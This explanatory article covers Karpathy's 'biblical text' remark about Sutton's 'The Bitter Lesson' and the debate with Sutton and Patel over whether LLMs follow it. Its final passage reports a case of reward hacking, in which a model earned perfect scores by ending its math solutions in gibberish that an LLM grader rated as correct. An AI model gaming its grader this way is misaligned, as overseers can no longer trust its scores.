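# Andrej Karpathy on "The Bitter Lesson" as "biblical text" for LLM researchers

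## What did Karpathy say, and what is the essay he compared to scripture?

Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, wrote that Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" had become "a bit of biblical text in frontier LLM circles". He published the post on his blog on 1 October 2025 and also on X. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. "Frontier" refers to the few companies that build the most capable LLMs. Sutton claims that in the long run, general methods that scale with computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain, and he calls this the bitter lesson.

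Karpathy made the remark after listening to *Richard Sutton*, a podcast episode that Dwarkesh Patel released on 26 September 2025. In it, Sutton doubted that LLMs follow the lesson, even though people cite his essay as their reason for making LLMs bigger. Karpathy offers the comparison to scripture "as background", and it sets up his joke that Sutton, who wrote the sacred text, has criticized its most devoted readers ("rough!"). He calls the episode "interesting and amusing" and softens the comparison further with the words "a bit of". He is describing what researchers quote and what they ask of a new idea, and he discusses whether the essay is right later in the post.

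Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, ran the AI team at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, and then returned to OpenAI for about a year. His website lists only educational videos after he left in 2024, and no post at an AI lab, so he wrote about frontier circles as a recent insider. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). 杨 (2026) reported in *卡帕西辟谣：我没从Anthropic离职* that in July he denied a rumour that he had already left. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trying actions and adjusting them to obtain more reward. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for that work and started his own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026).

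Karpathy writes that researchers routinely ask whether an idea is sufficiently "bitter lesson pilled", by which they mean "arranged so that it benefits from added computation for free". ("Pilled" is internet slang for being converted to a view.) A list of hand-written grammar rules fails this test, since adding more chips doesn't produce new rules. A network passes if its errors keep falling as its developers enlarge it and train it for longer. "For free" means that the improvement doesn't require anyone to have another clever idea about language. Karpathy says people use the answer as a proxy for whether an idea will work or is even worth pursuing. If he's right, the slogan has some influence over which research gets done.

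Researchers assume that LLMs themselves pass this test. Karpathy explains this by pointing to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation. He writes that with computation on the horizontal axis, "number go up and to the right".

Developers train an LLM in three main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of mostly human-written text. In supervised finetuning, developers train it on examples of the desired output, such as a question paired with a good answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. Karpathy points out that humans are involved in all three stages, since they wrote the text, curated the examples, and, as engineers, tune the mixture of RL tasks.

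### The argument of the essay

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is an essay of about two pages that Sutton posted on his website on 13 March 2019. He starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He calls this a generalization of Moore's law, the observation that chips keep getting denser at a steady rate. He writes that most AI research has proceeded as if the computation available to a program were constant. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve the program.

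In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton used the rule of thumb that computation doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it grows fourfold over a three-year project and about a hundredfold over ten years. So a researcher who spends three years coding expertise into a program may well have the best program when the project ends, and still lose to a much cruder one in year ten.

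Besides cheaper computation, Sutton's argument needs a second premise, that building in human knowledge and exploiting computation get in each other's way. Otherwise both kinds of program could gain equally from faster hardware, and the one with added expertise would keep its lead. He gives three reasons for the conflict: time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method, which makes it less suited to the general techniques that exploit computation. The third reason matters most, because it concerns the programs and would hold even if researchers had unlimited time and no attachment to their own approach. Sutton doesn't derive this generalization from anything, so its support has to come from history.

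Sutton's history begins with chess. The program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching many moves ahead through a huge number of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and Sutton remembers them as poor losers. They said that brute force may have won this time, but it wasn't a general strategy or the way people played.

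Speech recognition followed the same pattern more slowly. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, statistical models that infer the most likely sequence of hidden states from the sound. The statistical methods did much more computation and won. Over the following decades statistics came to dominate natural language processing. Deep learning then relied even less on human knowledge, and used even more computation and huge training sets.

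The last case is computer vision. Early researchers thought of seeing as a search for edges, for "generalized cylinders" (simple solid shapes that could make up an object), or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of distinctive patches in an image. Sutton writes that modern networks have discarded all of that and use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution means applying the same small pattern detector at every position in the image. But that is human knowledge too, because someone had to notice that a cat in the left corner is the same sort of thing as a cat in the right corner. The winning methods in Sutton's examples still contain built-in knowledge, but less of it than the losing methods, and of a more general kind.

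From these cases he draws a historical observation in four parts:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it personally satisfying.
3. In the long run it plateaus, and it even inhibits further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

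The lesson is bitter because people in the field were fond of the method that lost. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Search uses computation to try out possibilities and compare where they lead, while learning uses it to adjust the program based on data or experience. With more computation, both can do more of this useful work.

Sutton then writes, in a passage people quote less often, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. Because these belong to the outside world and their complexity is endless, he argues, designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture it. He ends by asking for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". This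 is a wish about what AI should be, and the four-part observation doesn't fully support it. Someone could accept all of the history and still be content with a machine that contains much of what people have discovered, if it worked.

### Go as the worked case

Karpathy, Patel and Sutton himself keep returning to the example of Go, which has all four parts. A Go player has a couple of hundred legal moves on most turns, against a few dozen for a chess player, so the computation needed to look ahead grows very quickly. Researchers sensibly put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. All of it proved "irrelevant, or worse", in Sutton's words, once others applied search effectively at scale, some 20 years later than in chess.

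Learning made that search practical. A program can learn a value function, which assigns each position a number predicting how the game will end, so it needn't follow every line of play to the last stone. Sutton explained the idea to Patel with chess. Taking an opponent's piece immediately makes a player more likely to win, so the prediction goes up, and that rise reinforces the move that led to the capture long before the game is over. The program can generate its own training games through self-play, playing against itself, so more computation gives it more games to learn from without anyone having to supply them.

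AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to imitate moves from records of human games, then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given the rules but no human games, and learned through self-play. AlphaZero extended the same method to chess and other games. Patel said that AlphaGo could beat any Go player, and that AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo "every single time". Sutton replied that the improvement came from dropping the human knowledge and learning from experience alone.

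This fits the essay very well. AlphaGo reached the top first with the help of human games, and a later program surpassed it without them. But this isn't a clean experiment because, as Patel mentioned in the same exchange, the later program also had a different architecture, so the absence of human games can't explain all of the gap. Go is also unusually well suited to machine learning. The rules fix exactly what every move does, so a program can play as many games as its budget allows, and each game ends with a clear winner. Sutton himself made the point about known rules in the Sequoia Capital interview. He said that in games "we know the model", whereas elsewhere an agent would have to learn what its actions lead to, and he thinks the field has hardly begun on that.

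### What Sutton did not write

Sutton accepts that human knowledge can help AI, though people often take the bitter lesson to mean that it is useless. In the essay's first paragraph, he writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. The second of the lesson's four parts is that built-in knowledge always helps for a while. He made the same point in the Sequoia Capital interview: "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge." He objects to what researchers do once they have grown attached to it. He also didn't claim that computation is enough without good ideas, and told the same interviewers that AI does need "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation.

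The essay also doesn't mention language models; the closest topics it covers are speech recognition and natural language processing. When the Sequoia partner Sonya Huang asked what had prompted it, Sutton said that he had given talks on the theme at least a year earlier, and that it owed at least as much to symbolic AI, the older programme of writing facts and rules into machines by hand, as to anything happening in 2019. Anyone who applies the lesson to LLMs is therefore extending it, whether or not they conclude that LLMs follow it. The text makes this difficult because Sutton warns against knowledge that researchers build in, yet counts speech recognizers, which learned from huge training sets of people talking, as a success for the lesson. He doesn't discuss whether the warning covers knowledge that comes in through the data, with no researcher choosing it item by item.

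He doesn't treat the lesson as permanent, either. When Patel asked him whether it would still hold once machines can do AI research, he answered "who cares about that?" and called it an empirical observation about one 70-year period that needn't apply to the next 70 years.

### Is it really treated like scripture?

Others in and around the industry describe the essay much as Karpathy does. Patel, talking to Sutton five days before Karpathy's post, called it "the most influential essay, perhaps, in the history of AI". Huang told Sutton in the summer of 2026 that she believed it was "the bible of the field", and that "bitter lesson pilled" may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings. The Next Web wrote that July that people in AI quote the essay constantly.

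Huang's second remark is the most useful of these because she is reporting something she hears at work, and it matches the habit Karpathy described. She attends those meetings as an investor, so the question seems to have spread from choosing research projects to choosing companies. The compliments are weaker evidence, because interviewers praise their guests and by 2026 Huang may just have been repeating a comparison that Karpathy had popularized.

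The essay has hundreds of formal citations on Google Scholar, according to The Daily Omnivore's *Bitter Lesson* (2026). That is a lot for two pages on a personal website, but very few compared with the standard papers on deep learning. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two studies that tested the essay's claim. One examined 20 years of proceedings from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, and found "a strong adherence" to the lesson's core principles. The other examined actor-critic algorithms, a family of methods in RL, Sutton's own field. It found that general techniques for stabilizing a network's training clearly outperformed improvements designed specifically for RL.

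None of this measures what Karpathy described. A vision paper can conform to the lesson even if its authors have never read Sutton, and a citation may come from someone who disagrees with him. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers at the frontier labs about how often they ask the "pilled" question, or whether the answer has ever ended a project. The only other evidence is testimony from a few well-placed people who talk to many of the same colleagues. Their accounts are consistent, and Karpathy had worked at OpenAI until the year before, so there is little reason to doubt that the habit exists. Its strength, and how it varies between labs, can only be guessed at.

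Retellings have overstated the remark. Aronchick, in *Ghosts vs. Animals*, presents the post as a frank admission "from inside the frontier LLM labs" and summarizes it as the man "who wrote our Bible" telling "us" that we're doing it wrong. Karpathy didn't write that, and he was not at a lab that October; Anthropic hired him more than seven months later. Aronchick also repeats hearsay that OpenAI engineers were "reportedly told to memorize" the essay, with no name, date or document to support it.

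## Why does Sutton doubt that language models follow his lesson?

Patel titled the podcast episode "Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end" and subtitled it "LLMs aren't Bitter-Lesson-pilled", but Sutton uses neither phrase in the interview. Patel suggested that, in Sutton's view, LLMs weren't "pilled", and Sutton replied that it was "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson.

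Sutton said that LLMs are clearly a way of using massive computation, and that they scale with it "up to the limits of the Internet", but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. Adding more of that knowledge makes them better, which feels good, and his essay warned about this pattern. He expects systems that learn from experience to perform much better and scale further. If they do, LLMs will become one more example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken. His criticism therefore depends on a forecast, and in September 2025 he could not point to a general system that had already overtaken LLMs.

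Later in the same conversation, Sutton said the success of LLMs was surprising but gratifying. Researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods", because they rely only on general principles, and called systems full of human knowledge "strong". Sutton counted LLMs as a success for the weak methods, which he said had "just totally won". So he doubts that LLMs follow his lesson only when he compares them with agents that learn from their own experience, not when he compares them with hand-written rules of grammar.

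### No goal, so no right answer

Sutton pictures an agent that senses, acts and receives rewards throughout its life. In his view, intelligence means changing those actions to get more reward. The right action is the one that brings reward, so the agent can check whatever people told it in advance. In pretraining, an LLM can check its predictions only against the words a person happened to write next. Sutton concludes that it has no "ground truth", and that what it learns can't even serve as a prior, an initial belief that later evidence can correct. A prior has to be a guess about something that can be right or wrong, and he thinks pretraining provides no such thing.

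Patel objected that an LLM does have a goal, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton replied that this doesn't count as a goal, because a correct prediction doesn't affect the tokens that arrive or anything else in the world.

This is a fair description of pretraining, but developers also train LLMs with RL. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions resembles ordinary planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He gave Sequoia Capital a clearer reason in 2026, saying that in mathematics we already know the permitted operations, and that Lean, a language in which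 a computer checks every step, determines where each one leads.

That concession limits the claim that LLMs have no goals to pretraining and to tasks where nobody can supply a checker. Programming has checkers too, since a programmer can run the code. When Patel brought up coding agents, Sutton turned to generalization, or whether training on some problems helps with others. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, will find a solution to the problems the network has seen. But Sutton said that nothing in the procedure favors a solution that carries over well to new ones. He thinks that if an LLM generalizes well, it's because researchers fiddled with it until it did, which would be another way for human knowledge to enter the model. He added that LLMs have seen so much text that nobody can be sure what they already knew, but this makes it equally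 hard for him to show that they aren't generalizing.

### Predicting people or predicting the world

Patel said that LLMs have the best world models anyone in AI has built. Sutton disagreed, because he thinks a world model predicts what will happen if the agent takes some action, while an LLM predicts what a person would say. In his view, an LLM mimics people, who have world models, without having one itself.

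But an LLM can predict events when asked. Patel gave the example of asking one what a user is likely to reply. Sutton agreed that it would answer the question properly, but said it had no prediction "in the substantive sense" because it won't be surprised by what follows, meaning that it won't adjust if something unexpected happens. Patel asked whether next-token prediction was exactly that, a prediction followed by an update. Sutton said that the next token is an action, the thing the model should say, and contains no information about how the world will respond.

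I think they were talking about different stages of a model's life.

In pretraining, a wrong prediction changes the network's weights, which counts as surprise in Sutton's sense, but the prediction can't affect the text, which was already written. When the model is in use, its output has consequences, but they don't change its weights. Reinforcement learning comes closest to what Sutton wants, because the model acts and the result changes its weights.

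The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Sutton reserves "goal", "prediction" and "world model" for what an agent gains through its own experience, so an LLM lacks them almost by definition. But an LLM's training text includes laboratory reports, computer logs and accounts of what people did and what happened as a result, and predicting these well takes more than knowing how people talk. Sutton's best reply is that an agent can test its knowledge against what happens next and correct it, which is a practical difference however one defines the terms.

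In a talk at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Sutton complained that the industry had taken world models to mean low-level simulators of physics, as 胡 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*. He said a proper world model should answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" An LLM can write several paragraphs in response, but with its weights fixed, it won't learn from how the job turned out.

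### No learning after release

This premise troubles Patel as well. A new employee becomes useful after a few months largely because of what they have learned about the company and its clients. Sutton explained the need for such learning with the big world hypothesis. He told Sequoia Capital that the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a severe approximation, which the agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Even though developers can teach a model what average people like, they can't teach it in advance what a particular client will want next spring.

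LLMs do adapt to their current input, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel described a model that tries one approach to a mathematics problem, finds that it's wrong and starts again. He wondered whether developers need only extend this ability over longer periods. That could be enough for learning a client's preferences, which can be recorded in a written note, but it is less convincing for learning a new skill. AlphaZero went from random play to beating every human through a very long series of changes to its weights, and written notes could not have done the same for the untrained network. An LLM starts from a far better position, but with its weights fixed it still has to interpret anything new using what it has already learned.

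Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now his business partner, told Sequoia Capital that it is hard to achieve continual learning by the obvious method, which is to let a model learn something in context, train the result into its weights, and repeat. If developers update a whole network on a single new example, they damage what it already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, avoids this by updating its model once on a whole batch of data from many users. Javed accepted that this is continual learning but considered it inefficient, because a person who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

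Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an example, and have the network learn these sizes too. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and use training to find out which are useful, a method called continual backprop that he and his colleagues published in *Nature*. Javed said developers couldn't switch an existing LLM over to these algorithms; they'd have to train a new one from scratch. Sutton hasn't yet put the pieces together, but hopes to do so "in the next couple years".

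### Why not start with an LLM?

Patel said that enthusiasts for scaling already expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, but think a model trained on human text is the best place to start. Sutton replied that in every case of the bitter lesson, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then used scalable methods. He said this didn't have to be a mistake in principle, but always had been in practice. Researchers get locked into the approach they started with, he said, and others overtake them with methods that scale better. He added that he was speculating about the psychology.

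This looks like the weakest of his premises. It is a claim about researchers' habits, which they can change, and Go counts against it. Sutton's former student David Silver worked on both AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaZero, which didn't, so that team wasn't locked in for long. Javed's commercial version of the argument seems stronger. He told Sequoia Capital that new algorithms will perform worse before they perform better, and that large labs with a product to sell can't easily accept this.

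Patel also argued that people start by imitating, as when a child tries to make its mother's sounds. Sutton flatly disagreed. He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes, though nobody shows them the correct movements. A child may want to make the same sound as an adult, but has no example of the muscle commands that would produce it. In the 2026 interview, Javed added that if he copied the exact movements Sutton's mouth and tongue make to say "Paris," he would produce a different sound because his body is different.

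The point about muscles is good, but it doesn't settle much about culture. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wants to know what allowed humans, unlike squirrels, to reach the moon. They disagree about what AI should reproduce first, and the history of chess and Go programs can't resolve this.

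### Patel's second thoughts

On 4 October 2025, eight days after the episode, Patel (2025) restated Sutton's case in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, saying that he now understood it much better. As Patel reads Sutton, LLMs use computation poorly. Most of an LLM's computation goes into running it for users, and it learns nothing from that. It learns only during training, which takes the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. The training data comes from people, and buying more chips doesn't help them produce it much faster. Even the tasks in RL are "human furnished playgrounds". Patel connects the complaint about frozen weights to the bitter lesson more closely than Sutton did in the interview, by treating frozen weights as a waste of computation.

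Patel still disagreed about where to start. He cited OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilization needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. Patel argued that human data might similarly be necessary for the first very capable systems and unnecessary for later ones. He noted that AlphaZero used much more computation than AlphaGo, and concluded that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at sufficient scale.

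He also argued that imitation is RL with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and earns a reward according to how well it did. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, and earns 1 for guessing it and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is *p*, so RL pushes *p* up. Pretraining pushes up the logarithm of *p*, which moves the weights in the same direction but by 1/*p* times as much. If *p* is one in a thousand, pretraining's step is a thousand times larger, because the text supplies the correct token and the model doesn't have to find it by chance. But in a one-token episode, nothing the model does affects what it sees next, and that effect is what Sutton cares about most.

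The same kind of arithmetic shows why imitation is so useful as a first stage. Patel wrote that an LLM learns roughly one bit from each RL episode, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, and a model that always fails learns nothing. An untrained network would practically never solve an Olympiad problem by chance. Pretraining on human text enables it to succeed sometimes, and RL can then improve it further. This is a strong answer to Sutton's claim that knowledge from imitation can't be a prior for anything.

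Patel acknowledged that the small amount of information current LLMs get from each episode is also a weakness. Animals learn from everything they observe, but researchers had told him that the simplest equivalent, finetuning a model on every token it observes, doesn't work very well. Sutton's design addresses this by having the agent learn its world model from all its sensations, of which the reward is only a small part. Patel suggested that an LLM might instead learn when to finetune itself, but said he was agnostic about whether that would work.

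Patel ultimately accepted that Sutton had identified real gaps in LLMs. They don't learn continually, they use examples very inefficiently, and they depend on human data that will run out. He still expects LLMs to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do intellectually. But he thinks the systems they then build will "almost certainly" follow Sutton's vision. Since the bitter lesson is about the long run, Patel is conceding most of what Sutton had claimed about it, though he rejects the idea that LLMs are the wrong place to start.

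### Sutton's position in 2026

When Sequoia Capital asked Sutton about LLMs, he said they were both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Learning from the internet first allowed an enormous increase in scale, he said, but its limits then begin to hold them back because the world is so much bigger than everything people have stored there. This is close to his 2025 answer but adds a sequence, in which LLMs follow the lesson until they run out of new text to learn from.

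Labs might escape that limit with synthetic data, which computers generate. Sutton called this "a big mistake". He argued that any program that generates such data describes a small world and will get the real one wrong in ways that matter, such as the wear in a robot's motors or what is going on in another person's mind. Javed objected that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, countered that developers can measure which dataset improves a model more, and that some self-driving companies do well training mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and fix them whenever they failed to match real driving. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

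In July 2026 Sutton praised AlphaGo and AlphaZero for showing how much a program can learn from simulated experience, in an interview that 金 (2026) published as *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*. AlphaZero learned only from such experience, so his objection can't be to artificial experience as such. The difference is that a Go simulator gets the rules exactly right, unlike a simulated street. It is less clear how much this matters for programming or mathematics, where computers can check the results.

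Sutton's side has become more accommodating about the starting point. Sutton had earlier told Patel that LLMs were "starting in the wrong place", but he has since said that prior knowledge and new learning "should be friends". Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pretraining as they want, and that the big disagreement is over not letting models learn afterwards. Sutton also called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough, but said they cover only 20 to 25% of intelligence. He did not explain how he arrived at that figure.

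Sutton's alternative is an architecture called OaK ("Options and Knowledge"). In a summary of a talk on it, Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he wrote that AI had "lost its way" as it became a huge industry. An OaK agent is supposed to invent its own abstractions, and NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps for doing so. The agent constructs a feature of its situation, sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns a way of acting that does so (an "option"), learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with that model. For example, a squirrel might notice the feature "at the bird feeder", learn to get there, learn that getting there leads to food, and then plan its morning around the feeder without thinking about each jump.

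Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to pursue these ideas. In his announcement, which The Next Web reported, Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and asked for "fundamentally new ideas". The lab wants its agents to learn from a stream of experience without storing or replaying it. Its long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters (weights) that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He thinks it could become possible in five to ten years.

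Sutton now has a commercial interest in the argument, and told 金 that he was raising money for the lab. But he held these views long before he had a company to fund, so the interest doesn't explain them. In the same interview, he said he was somewhat disappointed by the past eight years, when the industry focused on human data, and he welcomed AI agents as a chance to return to learning from experience. According to 胡, he acknowledged in his conference talk that nobody can build OaK immediately and that AGI might take another five, ten or even 20 years.

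## How did Karpathy answer Sutton?

Karpathy concedes several points to Sutton before he disagrees. He calls Sutton's criticism "not inadequate", because people are involved in every stage of an LLM's training. He also raises two questions that follow from the criticism: what labs will do when human text runs out, and how they can keep human bias out of a model trained on that text. And he admits that nobody has a single, clean algorithm that could be released into the world and learn from experience alone.

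Sutton has such an algorithm in mind. Karpathy traces the idea to mathematician Alan Turing's "child machine", a program that would learn as a child does, by interacting with the world. LLMs break many of that design's principles, so Karpathy thinks Sutton and Patel were "slightly speaking past each other".

Karpathy then asks whether the algorithm exists at all. He doubts that either of the reasons people usually give shows that it could exist, namely that AlphaZero learned Go from nothing and that animals learn without a training set.

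### Go and the zebra

Karpathy loves Go, but considers it "essentially a harder version of tic tac toe". It is simple and closed, and he finds it hard to see what would play the same role in the messy real world. He makes this point more precisely in another post, "Verifiability", which hsu.cy's *Note (2025-12-20 06:31)* (2025) excerpts. A program can practice a task if it can start again, make many attempts, and have each attempt scored automatically. Go meets all three conditions. A company founder can't replay the first year, and gets only a few attempts in a lifetime.

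Karpathy answers Sutton's squirrel example by arguing that animals don't start from nothing. He thinks much of what people call learning in young animals is maturation, and that the rest resembles finetuning of something powerful that was already there. A baby zebra, for example, can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. An untrained RL program begins with random actions, and a foal that twitched its muscles at random wouldn't be able to run after its mother. Karpathy concludes that evolution encoded a good starting point in the animal's DNA.

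The zebra is good evidence against the blank slate but weaker evidence against the bitter lesson, because evolution had no human experts or demonstrations. Variations arose over an enormous number of lives, and those that helped animals reproduce spread. This looks a lot like the large-scale search that Sutton's essay recommends. Karpathy gives a practical reason for not copying it: "We are not going to re-run evolution."

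### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

An LLM has billions of parameters too, and they need useful values before trial and error can work. Karpathy calls this the cold start problem. Labs can't evolve a starting point, but they have a huge number of internet documents, so they first train the network to imitate those and then use RL. He sums this up as "Pretraining is our crappy evolution", and describes it as one candidate solution.

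Karpathy had run into the cold start problem himself. In an interview Patel released on 17 October 2025, he recalled a project at OpenAI to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys at random hardly ever gets a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of an LLM, and he thinks his attempt came far too early. The project may have had other problems, but it supports his case more directly than the zebra example does, because it concerns the kind of machine that labs build.

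Patel objected that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse (a connection between brain cells). Evolution therefore seems closer to finding an algorithm for learning during life.

Patel's figure is, if anything, too high. The genome has about three billion letters, and each is one of four, so it holds two bits per letter, or 0.75 gigabytes in total. If the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, a common estimate, the genome has room for one bit per 17,000 of them. By comparison, an LLM with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. A short genetic rule can wire up many synapses, so inborn skills are still possible, and the zebra plainly has some. But the genome is too small for evolution to pass on a finished set of weights, as pretraining does.

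Karpathy agreed that the weights aren't stored in DNA. He said there must be "some miraculous compression", and that the genome encodes learning algorithms that take over after birth. He then answered on practical grounds, saying he wants to build useful things, doesn't know how to run evolution, and has found that imitating internet documents works.

Patel objected that the analogy seems to fail if evolution supplies a way to find knowledge and pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy said Patel was right to push back, but that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and develops internal circuits for general abilities such as in-context learning. On this account, only the circuits resemble what evolution provides.

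Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge that models memorize, because he thinks they rely on it too heavily. His example came from nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone he had just written. He had deliberately written his own code to coordinate several chips instead of using the standard component, and the coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. He wants a "cognitive core" that keeps the strategies for solving problems and looks up most facts. He guessed that a billion parameters might be enough, when the leading models had about a trillion.

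This brings him surprisingly close to Sutton's wish for agents that can discover things for themselves, but Karpathy would get there through human text. He suggested having capable models filter the training data, then training a small model to reproduce a better one's behavior. He offered no evidence that the model could still solve problems without most of the facts, so the cognitive core is a research proposal and can't yet be used to defend the analogy.

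### An ideal to pursue

Karpathy still thinks the bitter lesson is correct, but sees it as "something platonic to pursue, not necessarily to reach". He is alluding to Plato's perfect forms, such as the ideal circle that no drawn circle matches. A "platonically" bitter lesson pilled system would be a clean algorithm that learns from experience alone. LLMs fall short because people have engineered them so thoroughly. But he thinks they may be "practically" bitter lesson pilled, at least compared with a lot of what came before.

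The distinction turns a yes-or-no question into a matter of degree, which seems right for systems that improve with computation and also depend on people. It also turns the lesson into an ideal. Sutton presented it as an observation about which methods win, so if a system that learns from experience overtakes LLMs, researchers who treated the ideal as out of reach will have made the mistake he warned about.

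Karpathy attaches "double digit percent uncertainty" to his reading of the lesson and to his belief that LLM agents lack powerful ideas that researchers could still adapt from animals. He therefore sees at least a one-in-ten chance that he is wrong about each. He also cheers on people who disagree with him, especially those with more ambitious plans for following the lesson.

Karpathy's closing advice also leans towards Sutton. In RL, an agent exploits when it repeats the best action it knows instead of exploring others. Karpathy thinks frontier researchers may be a little too much in "exploit mode", building ever more benchmarks and tuning models to score well on them. He writes that "probably we are still not sufficiently bitter lesson pilled", and recommends animals as a source of ideas, including curiosity, fun, self-play and culture. This is consistent with the zebra argument, since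 curiosity could be worth copying even if animal brains don't start from scratch.

### Ghosts and animals

The post's title comes from Karpathy's claim that labs are instead "summoning ghosts", meaning imperfect replicas of people, distilled statistically from humanity's documents. He thinks further training might make ghosts more like animals. Or they might stay permanently different and still change the world, as planes differ from birds and still fly.

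Karpathy (29 November 2025), in *The space of minds*, explained the difference between animals and LLMs by what each has to do well. An animal faces many kinds of task, and failing at any of them can kill it, which pushes animals towards general competence. An LLM has to predict human text, earn rewards on the tasks its developers chose, and please enough users to do well in product tests. It can stay in use even if it can't count the letters in "strawberry". He calls this "commercial evolution", and thinks the difference in objective matters more than the differences in hardware or learning algorithm. If he's right, understanding a squirrel would help much less with understanding LLMs than Sutton expects it to help with understanding human intelligence.

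### Examples, rewards and memory

In an appendix to the original post, Karpathy agrees with Sutton that animals don't do supervised learning. An animal may watch another one act, but nobody directly dictates its actions, whereas pretraining and supervised finetuning give an LLM the exact output to produce. The nearest exception he can think of is an adult guiding a child's hand with a spoon, and even then he doubts that the child's brain is training on the movement. He suggests that human learning is closer to showing a model a math problem with a worked example, letting it attempt the problem, and rewarding it for a correct answer, which he classes as RL.

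Yet Karpathy doesn't think RL explains how people learn to do difficult things. Patel had asked Sutton how someone could learn from a reward as distant as the success of a startup. Sutton answered that temporal-difference learning, the technique behind his chess example, does this by using each change in the predicted outcome as a signal. Karpathy doesn't find this "particularly compelling", and believes something other than RL is going on. In the October interview he went further, saying that people use RL mostly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for problem-solving. This is in tension with his own suggestion about worked examples, and it contradicts Sutton, who regards trial and error as the basis of intelligence.

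Karpathy told Patel that "reinforcement learning is terrible", and gave a math problem as an example. A model makes 100 attempts, and three reach the right answer. Training then makes every step of those three more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it recovered. He compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw", because a long attempt yields a single number at the end. A person would review the solution and ask which parts had gone well. He added that everything before RL was much worse, because it only imitated people.

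This criticism applies more to the method he described than to Sutton's. Temporal-difference learning is supposed to give a signal at each step, so a wrong turn lowers the prediction even if the attempt eventually succeeds. But the predictions have to be good, and Karpathy gave a reason to worry about any learned scorer. In one case, developers used an LLM to grade a model's mathematics, and the model's scores suddenly became perfect. Its solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the grader's training data and that the grader happened to rate as certainly correct. Developers can train the grader to reject that string, but the new grader will have other weaknesses.

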